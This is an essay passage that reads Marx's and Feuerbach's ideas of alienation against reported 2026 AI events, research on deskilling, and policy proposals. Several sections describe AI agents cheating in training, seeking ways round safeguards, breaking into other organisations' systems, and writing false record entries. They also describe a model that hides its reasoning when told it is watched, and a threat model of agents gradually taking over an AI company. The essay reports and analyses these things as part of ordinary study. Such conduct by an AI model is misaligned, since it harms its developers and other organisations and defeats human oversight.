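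The agents did act against some of their makers. OpenAI's shareholders bore the cost, its research staff had their systems broken into, and Hugging Face, which had not made the agents, suffered most. The labellers in Kenya and the novelists in the training data probably lost nothing. The product therefore harmed its owner but probably not its worst-paid makers, whereas Marx's weaver suffered from a loom that benefited its owner.

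The agents had also grown more dangerous through people's labour. During training, the model mainly responsible for the attack tried to cheat more and more often, and the training then rewarded some of these attempts. After the attack, OpenAI moved staff from other work to security and safety. These people now work to contain something that they or their colleagues made, which is close to Marx's claim that past labour governs present labour. But their work also strengthened the company's control. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted it more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

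Anthropic's breaches are weaker evidence that the product is independent of its makers. If the testers drew the boundary in the wrong place, the models may have been doing roughly what the testers asked, but to the wrong organisations. The September case is harder to blame on carelessness, because it came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. The harm in that case seems to have been small, though.

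OpenAI's response to the attack is also relevant to *Inhuman Power*. The company paused part of its training and postponed its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost. If competition controlled OpenAI as completely as the price of cloth controls a village of weavers, it couldn't have afforded to do this. But a pause of some weeks is a limited test, and a product breaking into its maker's computers is also expensive.

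The agents briefly had some power of their own because nobody was watching closely. Cotra thinks that within about six months agents may be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. They could then interfere with its monitoring, draw in newer and more capable models, and gradually take control of the company as it left more of its work to them. She regards the attack as more than halfway to a takeover by AI. This is her personal opinion, extrapolated from a comparison with cases of cheating six months earlier. Greenblatt's finding about deception counts somewhat against it. Cotra replies that techniques meant to fool a scorer would also work on people who read the same records, and some of the agents' false entries did get into the records that the investigators read.

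### Is a malfunction alienation?

When a boiler bursts in a mill, it endangers the weavers, but nobody would say that the explosion had alienated them from the boiler, because the boiler failed to do what its makers and its owner wanted. Marx's loom lowers the weaver's wage by working perfectly. If the attack on Hugging Face was a malfunction, it seems to be like the boiler explosion, and so not a case of alienation.

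There is good evidence that it was one. OpenAI lists faults in its training, tests and monitoring, and says it is repairing them. It also retested the model with the set-up used for the public version of ChatGPT, and found that attempts to break into other systems could become more than a hundred times rarer. Better design may therefore reduce the problem, whereas a better-designed loom would not have returned the £6 to Marx's weaver.

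Unlike a boiler, the agents looked for ways round their safeguards, with skill and persistence, and when one way failed they tried another. That makes this kind of malfunction much more dangerous than a burst boiler, because a more capable system can do more harm when it goes wrong. But danger is a separate matter from alienation. A farmer is not alienated from a dangerous and determined bull when it breaks down a gate.

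A more Marxist answer is that the way people organise work can cause accidents. Mill hands lost fingers in unguarded machines year after year, partly because guards cost money and owners were competing. If AI companies keep having accidents like these and keep building more capable agents because their rivals do, the accidents will become a regular result of the industry. The people who work in it could then say, as the mill hands could, that a process they keep going also puts them at risk. The events of 2026 don't yet establish this. OpenAI says its monitors were not running on the tests in question because it had not extended its protections to all its internal tests, and it does not mention competition.

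The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* would meet the objection fully, since every system in it may do exactly what its owner wants. People would lose their influence as a result of building, buying and relying on the systems. This scenario comes closest to what Marx meant by an alien power, but it is still a prediction. The attack did happen, but much of it was a fault that engineers can work on.

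### Who makes the next model?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work, so the figure is better evidence of a rapid rise than of the exact share. Kirk would also be suspicious of the word "leads", because it credits the product with research that employees may have planned, checked and corrected.

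Still, if a model does part of the work on its successor, it is no longer clear who the makers are. Factories in Marx's time already used machine tools to build other machine tools, and he would have counted a lathe as stored-up labour that passed into the new machine, not as a maker. Pasquinelli takes the same approach to AI. He calls machine learning "the automation of automation" because it automates even the design of machines, but he traces everything it can do to people's collective knowledge.

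Suppose people make the first model without any help, and each later model is half the work of people and half the work of the model before it. Half of the fourth model then comes from the people who worked on it, a quarter from those who worked on the third, and an eighth each from those who worked on the second and the first, so all of it comes from people. If people then stop working on new models, the tenth will still come entirely from people, but perhaps from nobody who is still at the company. Marx's definition would still give the same answer, but it would be less and less useful to the current staff for understanding their own situation.

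It also assumes that the model adds nothing of its own. *Inhuman Power* disputes this, arguing that a general enough AI could itself perform labour in Marx's sense. Part of each new model would then have no human maker, and people would have less reason to call the model a product of their own abilities. If Cotra is right, there is a more urgent reason to ask who is doing the work, because whoever trains a model influences what it later pursues. A model that had picked up unintended aims and led the research on its successor could pass those aims on.

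AI researchers have bargaining power because their employer would find it hard to replace them. OpenAI's employees could force the return of their chief executive in 2023 because the company could not build its models without them. If a model led most of the research, the directors could consider dismissing the researchers, who would have helped to make the model that replaced them.

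## Do people give their own abilities away to AI systems?

Feuerbach described believers who credit God with their own reason, love and goodness and then think poorly of themselves. This differs from losing a job to a model, since a researcher who loses hers may be as good at research as before. If Feuerbach's account also applies to AI, we would expect people to credit AI systems with human powers and to lose those powers as they do so. Researchers have collected evidence on both points.

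### Who thinks a chatbot has a mind?

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

Today's chatbots are far more convincing. The University of Waterloo press release *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of Americans surveyed think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, but this figure counts everyone who allowed some possibility of it, including any who thought it very unlikely. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites another study in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner.

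People sound more sceptical when researchers ask them for a probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median member of the public put the chance that AI systems already had experiences at 5 per cent, and the median researcher at 1 per cent. For 2100, the medians were 60 and 70 per cent. The survey is more than two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Opinion about the future also varies widely. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* reports a survey of 1,202 Americans in which 45 per cent thought AI could never become conscious and 23 per cent thought it could.

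In *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys people in more than 70 countries, reports a higher figure for what people have felt, with 36.3 per cent having felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure combines two different experiences, since someone may feel understood by a chatbot because its reply was apt, without thinking it is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically studied which states of mind people express when they call a chatbot conscious. In CIP's survey, 27.6 per cent would rely on an AI's emotional support even if they knew it wasn't genuine, so people can want comfort from a chatbot without any illusion about it.

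Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a person without having experiences. Most of the public thought an AI would need experiences to match a person as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. Most of the AI researchers did not think any ability on the list required experiences. As AI systems write better books, anyone who shares the public's view will have to conclude either that these systems are conscious or that writing a complex book does not require experiences.

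A chatbot can also encourage the belief because it answers, whereas believers in Feuerbach's God have to supply both sides of the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. All of them took the chatbot to be sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed feelings or implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 3.9 times as likely to do so in its next three messages. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how common the belief is.

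### Belief and obedience

In Feuerbach's account, the being that people credit with their own powers also directs them. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that in three survey rounds in 2025, people said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This need not mean submission, because the same people had little trust in traditional institutions, and someone can prefer a chatbot to their member of parliament without obeying it. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered American voters wanted people always to treat AI as a tool under human control.

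Believing that an AI has a mind does not seem to make people follow it either. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes between crediting a model with experience, such as emotions, and crediting it with intelligence, such as planning. Comșa reports that people who credited it with consciousness were, if anything, less willing to take its advice. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because, for instance, people who use chatbots for company don't use them for facts. Still, Feuerbach would lead one to expect the opposite, since a believer who thinks that God loves her does not usually trust him less for it.

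### Are developers building a god?

Some of the people who make AI talk about it in religious terms. Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, describes a former Google engineer who founded a church to worship AI and registered it with the American tax authorities. She also mentions reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can). She traces this talk to George Boole, who hoped his algebra would reveal the mind of God, and to Marvin Minsky, who rejected the idea of a soul but imagined people moving into machine bodies when their own bodies wore out. She concludes that AI has become a modern religion, or at least a movement structured like one.

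Her examples show how some prominent people talk, which is weak evidence about the thousands who build AI. Some of the quotations also don't mean what she takes them to mean. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he prays to be on God's side, which assumes a God that OpenAI did not make. She quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, as saying that AI is "about creating God", but he was describing the rhetoric around AGI and added that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI.

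Even those who mean it literally differ from Feuerbach's believers, because they know they are building the thing, and projection requires people not to recognise their own part in it. Developers come closer to that mistake when they say superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, an assumption Labowe-Stoll finds among both enthusiasts and pessimists. One engineer may be right that it would come without her, but it would not come if all the engineers stopped. When they all say it is coming regardless, they leave their own work out of the explanation.

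### Vallor's mirror

In *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) compares AI systems with mirrors. Models learn from records of what people have written and done, so users see in them a reflection of human intelligence, with the most common patterns enlarged. On her view, a model does not think, just as a reflection in a mirror does not breathe. Feuerbach called God the mirror of man, but he thought that people saw themselves there without their faults. On Vallor's account, AI systems also reflect people's faults, because the records contain them.

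Vallor worries less that people will worship AI than that they will use it to repeat their past. If a company uses a model trained on its past choices to select staff, the model will tend to favour the sort of people the company has always hired. Vallor holds that human beings have to decide what to become, and that they can lose the habit of deciding. People who mistake a reflection of their past for a superior mind may let it settle questions that they ought to reopen.

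Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror explains where a model's abilities come from better than it explains what a model can do with them. A reflection only does what the person in front of it is doing, but the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 found security flaws nobody had known about. Vallor could reply that the agents combined techniques people had already written down. That is probably true in large part, but most human discoveries also combine existing techniques.

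### What is left after unmasking

If Feuerbach was right that God is a projection of human qualities, and everyone came to agree with him, nothing would remain to answer prayers or punish sins. But a chatbot would still translate a letter or correct a program just as well if everyone came to agree that it feels nothing and that all its knowledge came from people.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives a further reason not to dismiss talk of an AI's mind as mere projection. Users can generally predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful and honest character with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the success of such predictions about humans shows that beliefs and desires really exist. One might say the same of the model, though that may go too far, since people also predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to save its queen. Still,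 the user's predictions generally succeed, unlike those of a farmer who tries to predict the harvest from what God wants.

Feuerbach's cure of unmasking could correct some of people's exaggerations about AI, but it would not change what AI systems can do. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users misjudged language models' abilities because they took fluent writing as a sign of understanding. Someone who learned this might be more careful about asking a model for help with an unusual problem. The impression of a mind is harder to correct, and the same article cites studies in which people still attributed a mind to a system after learning that it was artificial.

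### Learning with help

People don't lose an ability just by crediting an AI with it. Someone can think that ChatGPT writes beautifully and still write as well as before. The experiments on loss of ability test what happens when people let ChatGPT write for them.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a test without help. Some classes practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, others with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent, but those pupils scored 17 per cent lower on the test than pupils who had practised without AI. The version that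 gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and those pupils did about as well on the test as the ones without AI. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the half with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code. The research was done at Anthropic, which sells such assistants and probably would have preferred a different result.

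Other experiments have found gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor carefully designed by their instructors as from a good class, and in less time. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira et al., 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort and still wrote better letters without it afterwards, apparently because its examples had shown them how to write a good one. The Turkish pupils, by contrast, could get an answer without seeing how to reach it.

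An earlier alarm about computers and memory also gives reason for caution. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported that hard questions make people think of computers, and that people remember facts less well when they expect a computer to save them. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 prominent social science experiments, including the paper's test of the first claim, which failed to replicate. Schooler and Storm (2021) found support for the second claim, but only when people had reason to trust the computer to save the facts. This is the closest the experiments come to Feuerbach's pattern, since people remembered less when they believed something else was remembering for them. But they were trusting a computer to store information, which doesn't require thinking it wise.

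### Can people lose a skill they already have?

The pupils and programmers failed to gain an ability, but the best-known evidence of people losing one comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out such growths on the screen. All 19 doctors were very experienced. In examinations without the software, they found growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

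The doctors may not have lost any skill, despite the alarming fall of six percentage points in so short a time. The study was not randomised, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been rushed. With the software on, they found growths in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something besides the doctors' skill had probably changed.

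Professional players of the board game Go have improved since programs began to beat their champions in 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play barely changed for decades, then rose after 2016. The players studied the programs but still had to choose every move themselves. Yet Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019 because he no longer saw much point in using his skill. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

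### Motivation and ownership

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as writing a performance review or an email. Those who had AI help did the first task better, but the improvement did not carry over when they did a different task alone. During that second task they felt less interested and more bored than before, though more in control than they had with the AI. The lower interest afterwards and the weaker sense of control while using AI both sound like Marx's alienation from the activity. But the experiments measured feelings shortly after a task, so they don't show whether someone who uses AI every day stays bored or gets used to it.

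Draxler and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked people to write postcards with the help of a language model. The participants did not feel that the AI's text was theirs, though they felt more ownership when they had more influence on it, but they often did not name the AI as an author. They were more likely to give credit when they believed that a human ghostwriter had written the text. The two studies were small, with 30 and 96 participants, and only postcards were at stake. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, raise a harder case, in which a tool produces work that its user doesn't know enough to produce, and ask whether she can still take responsibility for it.

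The people with the postcards took credit for something they felt they had not done, whereas Feuerbach's believer does a good deed and gives God the credit.

### A transfer, or missed practice?

If people were transferring their abilities to AI, the AI would gain what they lose. None of these experiments shows that. The Turkish pupils' algebra skills did not pass into the chatbot, which would have been just as good if they had never used it. The people whose abilities did go into the models, such as novelists and data workers, still have them.

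It is also too early to call the effect temporary. People may later learn what they missed, but none of these studies followed them for long enough to find out. The evidence best supports the conclusion that people learn less when a tool does the part of the work that would have taught them, and that a tool that leaves them that part can be harmless or even help. The effect depends on how people use the tool, and it can occur even if they don't think the tool has a mind.

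### Liberatory alienation

Some losses of ability may be worthwhile, according to an argument called "liberatory alienation". People have always given up some skills and gained others. Roman soldiers once knew how to make their own sandals, and Polynesian sailors could cross the Pacific by the stars. On this view, Marx put too much weight on productive labour as the human essence. Machines take over what is mechanical in people, including much of the routine work of writing, and leave them their creativity, agency and capacity for joy. The change can be painful for a person whose skill becomes worthless, but it frees society as a whole.

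In a dialogue by Plato that Schiller and colleagues discuss, King Thamus warns that writing will give people reminders, not memory. He was right that people who can write memorise less, but almost nobody would now give up writing. The argument is only that people need not hand creative work over to machines, which could be true even if machines can be creative.

The view that AI frees people to be more human assumes that they choose which tasks to hand over and keep the time they save. A screenwriter whose studio drafts its episodes with a chatbot did not make that choice, and may have to spend the time looking for work. The view also assumes that a human core remains, but people can change their minds about what belongs to it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research showing that exposure to language models changes which attributes people consider uniquely human. If people define being human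 as whatever machines have not taken over, machines will always seem to have freed them to be more human.

A more practical difficulty is that people need some of these skills to check the work they hand over. A soldier who buys his sandals can tell whether they fit without knowing how to make them. But the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code. At a company where a model writes much of the code for its successor, an engineer who has given up that skill can no longer tell whether the model has done the work properly, though she is free to do other things.

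## What would end the alienation, for Marx and for the makers of AI?

An engineer who has lost the skill of finding errors in code can regain it by practising, but a weaver in 1844 couldn't come to own the loom by changing her habits. Marx therefore looks for a remedy in how people organise production together. He spends much of his time explaining why other people's remedies would fail.

### Higher pay and crude communism

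Marx says a forced rise in wages would only pay the slave better, because in wage labour work is still "the servant of the wage" and not an end in itself. He sees wages and private property as parts of one arrangement, so neither can end without the other. He also doubts that the rise would last, since only force could maintain it.

Marx is too dismissive of higher pay. Suppose the weaver who adds £10 of value a week strikes and wins a raise from £6 to £8. Her employer now keeps £2 a week instead of £4, so he needs a hundred weeks rather than fifty to save £200 for the loom that will weaken her position. Higher pay feeds her and slows the growth of his power. But Marx is right that it gives her no say over what she weaves or when she stops.

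Marx thinks equal wages would only put society in the employer's place, and in the third manuscript he develops this into a criticism of what he calls crude communism. Its supporters want to turn private property into everybody's property. Everyone would become a worker, and the community would act as a single capitalist, paying them all the same wage. Marx thinks envy drives this programme, because its supporters want to destroy whatever people cannot share equally, including talent. His harshest comparison is with a proposal to replace marriage by holding women in common, which would leave women as property with more owners.

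Marx's own remedy is to abolish private property in a way that gives people back the powers they have put into it. They would produce for one another as free and social beings, and the products would enrich everybody's life. Marx thinks private property has taught people that a thing is theirs only when they possess it or use it up. Yet a neighbour who hears a piano through the wall may get much more from it than an owner with no ear for music. Marx adds that, although Feuerbach's believers could end their alienation by changing their ideas, actual private property disappears only when people act.

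Marx also claims that the workers' emancipation would free everyone, because every kind of servitude is a variation on the worker's relation to production. He gives no argument for this, and his own example counts against it. Husbands ruled over wives long before there were mills, and could continue to do so after the weavers took over the mills.

### Relations, not machines

Marx blames alienation on the relation between workers and owners, not on the machines that English textile workers had smashed a generation earlier. He does write, in his pages on estranged labour, that machines replace some workers and turn others into machines. But he blames ownership because the same loom would help a weaver who owned it.

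This is right about a loom that already exists, but an owner also chooses which looms to buy. If he wants to pay lower wages, he will look for one that a beginner can run. Weavers who chose for themselves might prefer a loom that was easier on their backs and still needed their skill. Some of the relation is therefore built into the machine, and it would remain under new owners until they could replace the machine.

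Marx says very little about how people would run things afterwards. "Estranged Labour" breaks off before the comparison he had promised between private property and "truly human and social property". He never explains who would decide how many looms to build, how the weavers would learn what people in Hamburg want to wear, or what would happen to someone who voted against the plan. In 1873 he mocked a reviewer for wanting him to write recipes for the cookshops of the future. It is sensible not to draw up a detailed plan for people who will have to make their own decisions, but without one nobody can say whether the remedy would work.

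### What state ownership shows

By the late 1930s the Soviet state owned nearly all industry in the country. Factory workers still worked for wages, often at piece rates, under a manager they had not chosen. From 1940 until 1956 they could go to prison for leaving their jobs without permission. The Hungarian writer Miklós Haraszti worked in a Budapest tractor factory in the early 1970s, and the authorities prosecuted him for the book he wrote about it. He described men racing through their paid work to meet the rates. In spare moments they used the factory's machines to make small things for themselves out of scrap, which gave them a pleasure the paid work never did.

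So a state can own the factories without much changing the worker's relation to his work. That fits Marx's criticism of crude communism, though most of the governments that did this claimed him as their authority. Haraszti's account doesn't show that people could never produce freely and in common, because his workmates had no vote on what the factory made and no independent union. Yugoslavia came closer to testing whether people could. From 1950 elected workers' councils had formal control of its factories, but the managers usually knew more and got their way, and the factories still had to compete for customers.

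A defender of Marx can say of every such case that the workers never really had control. This is often true, but if it is offered for every failure, no failure could count against the remedy. The cases also suggest a difficulty that Marx overlooks. Somebody has to take over the property on everyone's behalf, and whoever does has reasons to keep control of it.

### Licences and payments

Paying writers whose books train AI models would resemble a rise in wages. A licence would go further than the payments authors received in the settlement over pirated books, because the company would have to ask first. A novelist could refuse or allow only some uses. She would regain some control over her book but none over the model, which the company would build from other people's books if she refused.

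Marx's remark about the slave doesn't apply to her, because she wasn't alienated when she wrote the book. The payment compensates her for a loss. Regular payments, though, could create alienation. If the company paid well for the kind of prose its model lacked, some novelists would start writing it for the money, and would be in much the same position as the screenwriters who work for Mercor.

### A share for the public

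In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund (Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes the bill and its precedents). The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions. Sanders argued that the companies had built AI out of books, songs, code and conversations that people had produced over generations. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership", and that everybody who makes anything draws on past inventions.

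The reply is a good answer to the claim that the public already owns the models. Marx faced the same difficulty with the loom. But Sanders could set ownership aside and argue that people should have a vote on decisions that will affect them so much.

OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. It offered the government a 5 per cent stake, according to a *Financial Times* report that Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* summarises. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 per American. Norway's oil fund, by comparison, holds more than $390,000 per citizen. Unless the shares carried enough votes to decide anything, the stake would give Americans money but no control over the company.

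Sanders's version would give real control, but it is unclear who would hold it. The publisher Steve Forbes objected that a government which owns AI companies would be both regulator and participant. Marx might have objected too, but because a fund that pays everyone a dividend makes everyone a small capitalist with an interest in the companies' growth. The fund would also belong only to Americans, though the models draw on the writing of people all over the world, and many of the people who label the data live in Kenya or Colombia.

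A cooperative of everyone who contributed would include these people, but it would have many millions of members, and a novelist's vote would carry about as little weight as her book does in the training data. A cooperative of the laboratory's own staff would be easier to run, but it would not change the position of the novelist or the labeller. It would also still have competitors, as the weavers did after they bought their mill.

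### A say for employees

Employees could also demand a say without owning anything. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, makes the fullest case for this. A laboratory can't replace a dozen of its best researchers as easily as Starbucks can replace a barista, so those researchers could bargain without winning a formal union election. American law protects even two employees who act together over their working conditions, which would include the prospect of AI automating their jobs.

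The essay's most interesting proposal concerns rivalry between laboratories. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and argue that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike rather than build it. If both groups refused, neither company would have to fear that the other would build the model first. The essay concedes that such an agreement might be illegal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

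Unlike a dividend, this would let researchers at competing companies meet as more than competitors and give each some influence over the purposes she works for. But the plan depends on workers being hard to replace. A supplier can replace a labeller in a day, so the labellers would gain nothing unless the researchers bargained for them too. The researchers may also lose their own advantage, since, according to the essay, AI could start making them obsolete as soon as 2027.

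### Keeping systems under human direction

Engineers who worry about an AI agent acting on its own have a different kind of remedy. They test how models behave, read the reasoning that models write out, and examine the numbers inside them for signs of hidden aims. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes why the first two methods are becoming less reliable. In safety tests, OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. Rodriguez reports that the testers could not say whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

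Outside inspectors might help. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi describes their work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. Apollo may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are better than those in the labellers' confidentiality agreements.

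If this work succeeded completely, the models would do what the company wanted, and no agent would break into its maker's computers. Researchers would no longer fear their product acting against them. But the company would still own the model and choose its purposes, and the work of labelling would not change.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures the next day and, according to Willison, 1,324 by early August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count that uses LinkedIn for staff numbers. About 10 per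 cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. So the signatories were a small minority, though many were very senior.

They write that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that expects superhuman AI to be disastrous, found this too mild. He said that if experts disagreed in this way about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

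Employees had made collective demands before. In 2024 a group from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection when they spoke about risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The 2026 statement is about the whole process they work in. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described "a deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. His colleague Geoff Penington said that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find. He is a clear example of someone whose own successful work has begun to look like a threat to him.

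The statement is much closer to Marx's account of an inhuman power than to his account of the owner's power. It contains no complaint about an employer. Owners signed it too, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. A sceptic will say that weavers should be suspicious of a petition their employer helped to write, since a rule that binds every company may suit the leading ones. But a mill owner who would like to keep his weavers at £6 also has an honest reason to want the same rule for his rivals. The signatures alone can't show which motive the companies had, but what they did next is some evidence.

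### What has followed

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei proposed that they give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised the same. According to thezvi, the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell short of that promise because evaluators get only some of what an employee could see.

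At the end of November Amodei published a second essay proposing legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists steps that Anthropic took by itself. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, set itself an experimental waiting period of 14 days, and moved more than 100 people from improving its models to safety and security. These steps slowed its development of new models, so competition had left it some room to slow down. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first.

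Anthropic's lobbying is evidence on the other side. In the autumn it was circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could stop a model's training only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in one particular court. The order would lapse after 45 days, and the states would lose their own power to intervene. Wiblin describes the draft in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* and objects that it would make the power to stop training very hard to use. Amodei's second essay takes nearly the opposite position, since he wants the states to remain free to pass stricter rules. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the essay but predicted that the company would go on opposing strong laws, and said he would love to be wrong. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collects this and other reactions.

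The government has done little of what the signatories asked. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The American office that tests AI systems has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, but they have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar want to go much further than the signatories, and have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

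Companies that try to agree on a slower pace among themselves may break cartel laws, which protect customers from firms that conspire to sell less and charge more. To an outsider, a pact to delay better models looks rather similar. This is another reason the signatories went to the government.

### Which forms would each proposal remove?

None of these proposals would remove even one of the four forms for all three groups of makers.

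| Proposal | Product | Activity | Species-being | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and payments | Makers get money, and can refuse; the company keeps the model | No change, or writers begin to write for the fee | No change | Writers and users still don't know of each other |
| Public ownership | Citizens share the income, and control if they have the votes | No change in who sets the tasks | No change | Citizens become joint owners, in one country |
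| Staff cooperative | Researchers own the model | Researchers set their own aims, under competition | Researchers can work for their own purposes | Labellers and writers stay outside |
| A say for employees | The company still owns it | Researchers can refuse some tasks | They can resist purposes they reject | Rivals may become allies; labellers stay outside |
| Technical control | The model stops acting against the company and its staff | No change | No change | No change |
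| Slower development | The same owners, with more time to understand it | Less pressure from the race | No change | Less rivalry between companies |

The labellers gain least, because none of these proposals includes the modest changes to pay and contracts that would help them most.

### Two diagnoses

A Marxist asks who owns the model and whose purposes it serves, while an AI safety engineer asks whether it will do what its developers intend. They can accept each other's facts and still each think the other is addressing the wrong problem.

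If the American government had bought OpenAI a week before the attack on Hugging Face and kept the staff, tests and computers as they were, the agents would have had the same impossible tasks and the same gaps in monitoring. They would presumably still have broken in. A public owner might eventually have spent more on monitoring, since it would worry less about a rival's next release. But it would have had to solve the same technical problem, because owners' decisions alone don't control an agent that nobody is monitoring.

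Suppose instead that OpenAI's engineers had solved the problem and every agent did exactly what the company wanted. Lindsay would still have been tagging videos at $16 an hour for a different company, and the novelist would still have had no claim on the model. "Human direction" always means direction by particular people, and technical work on control doesn't settle who they are.

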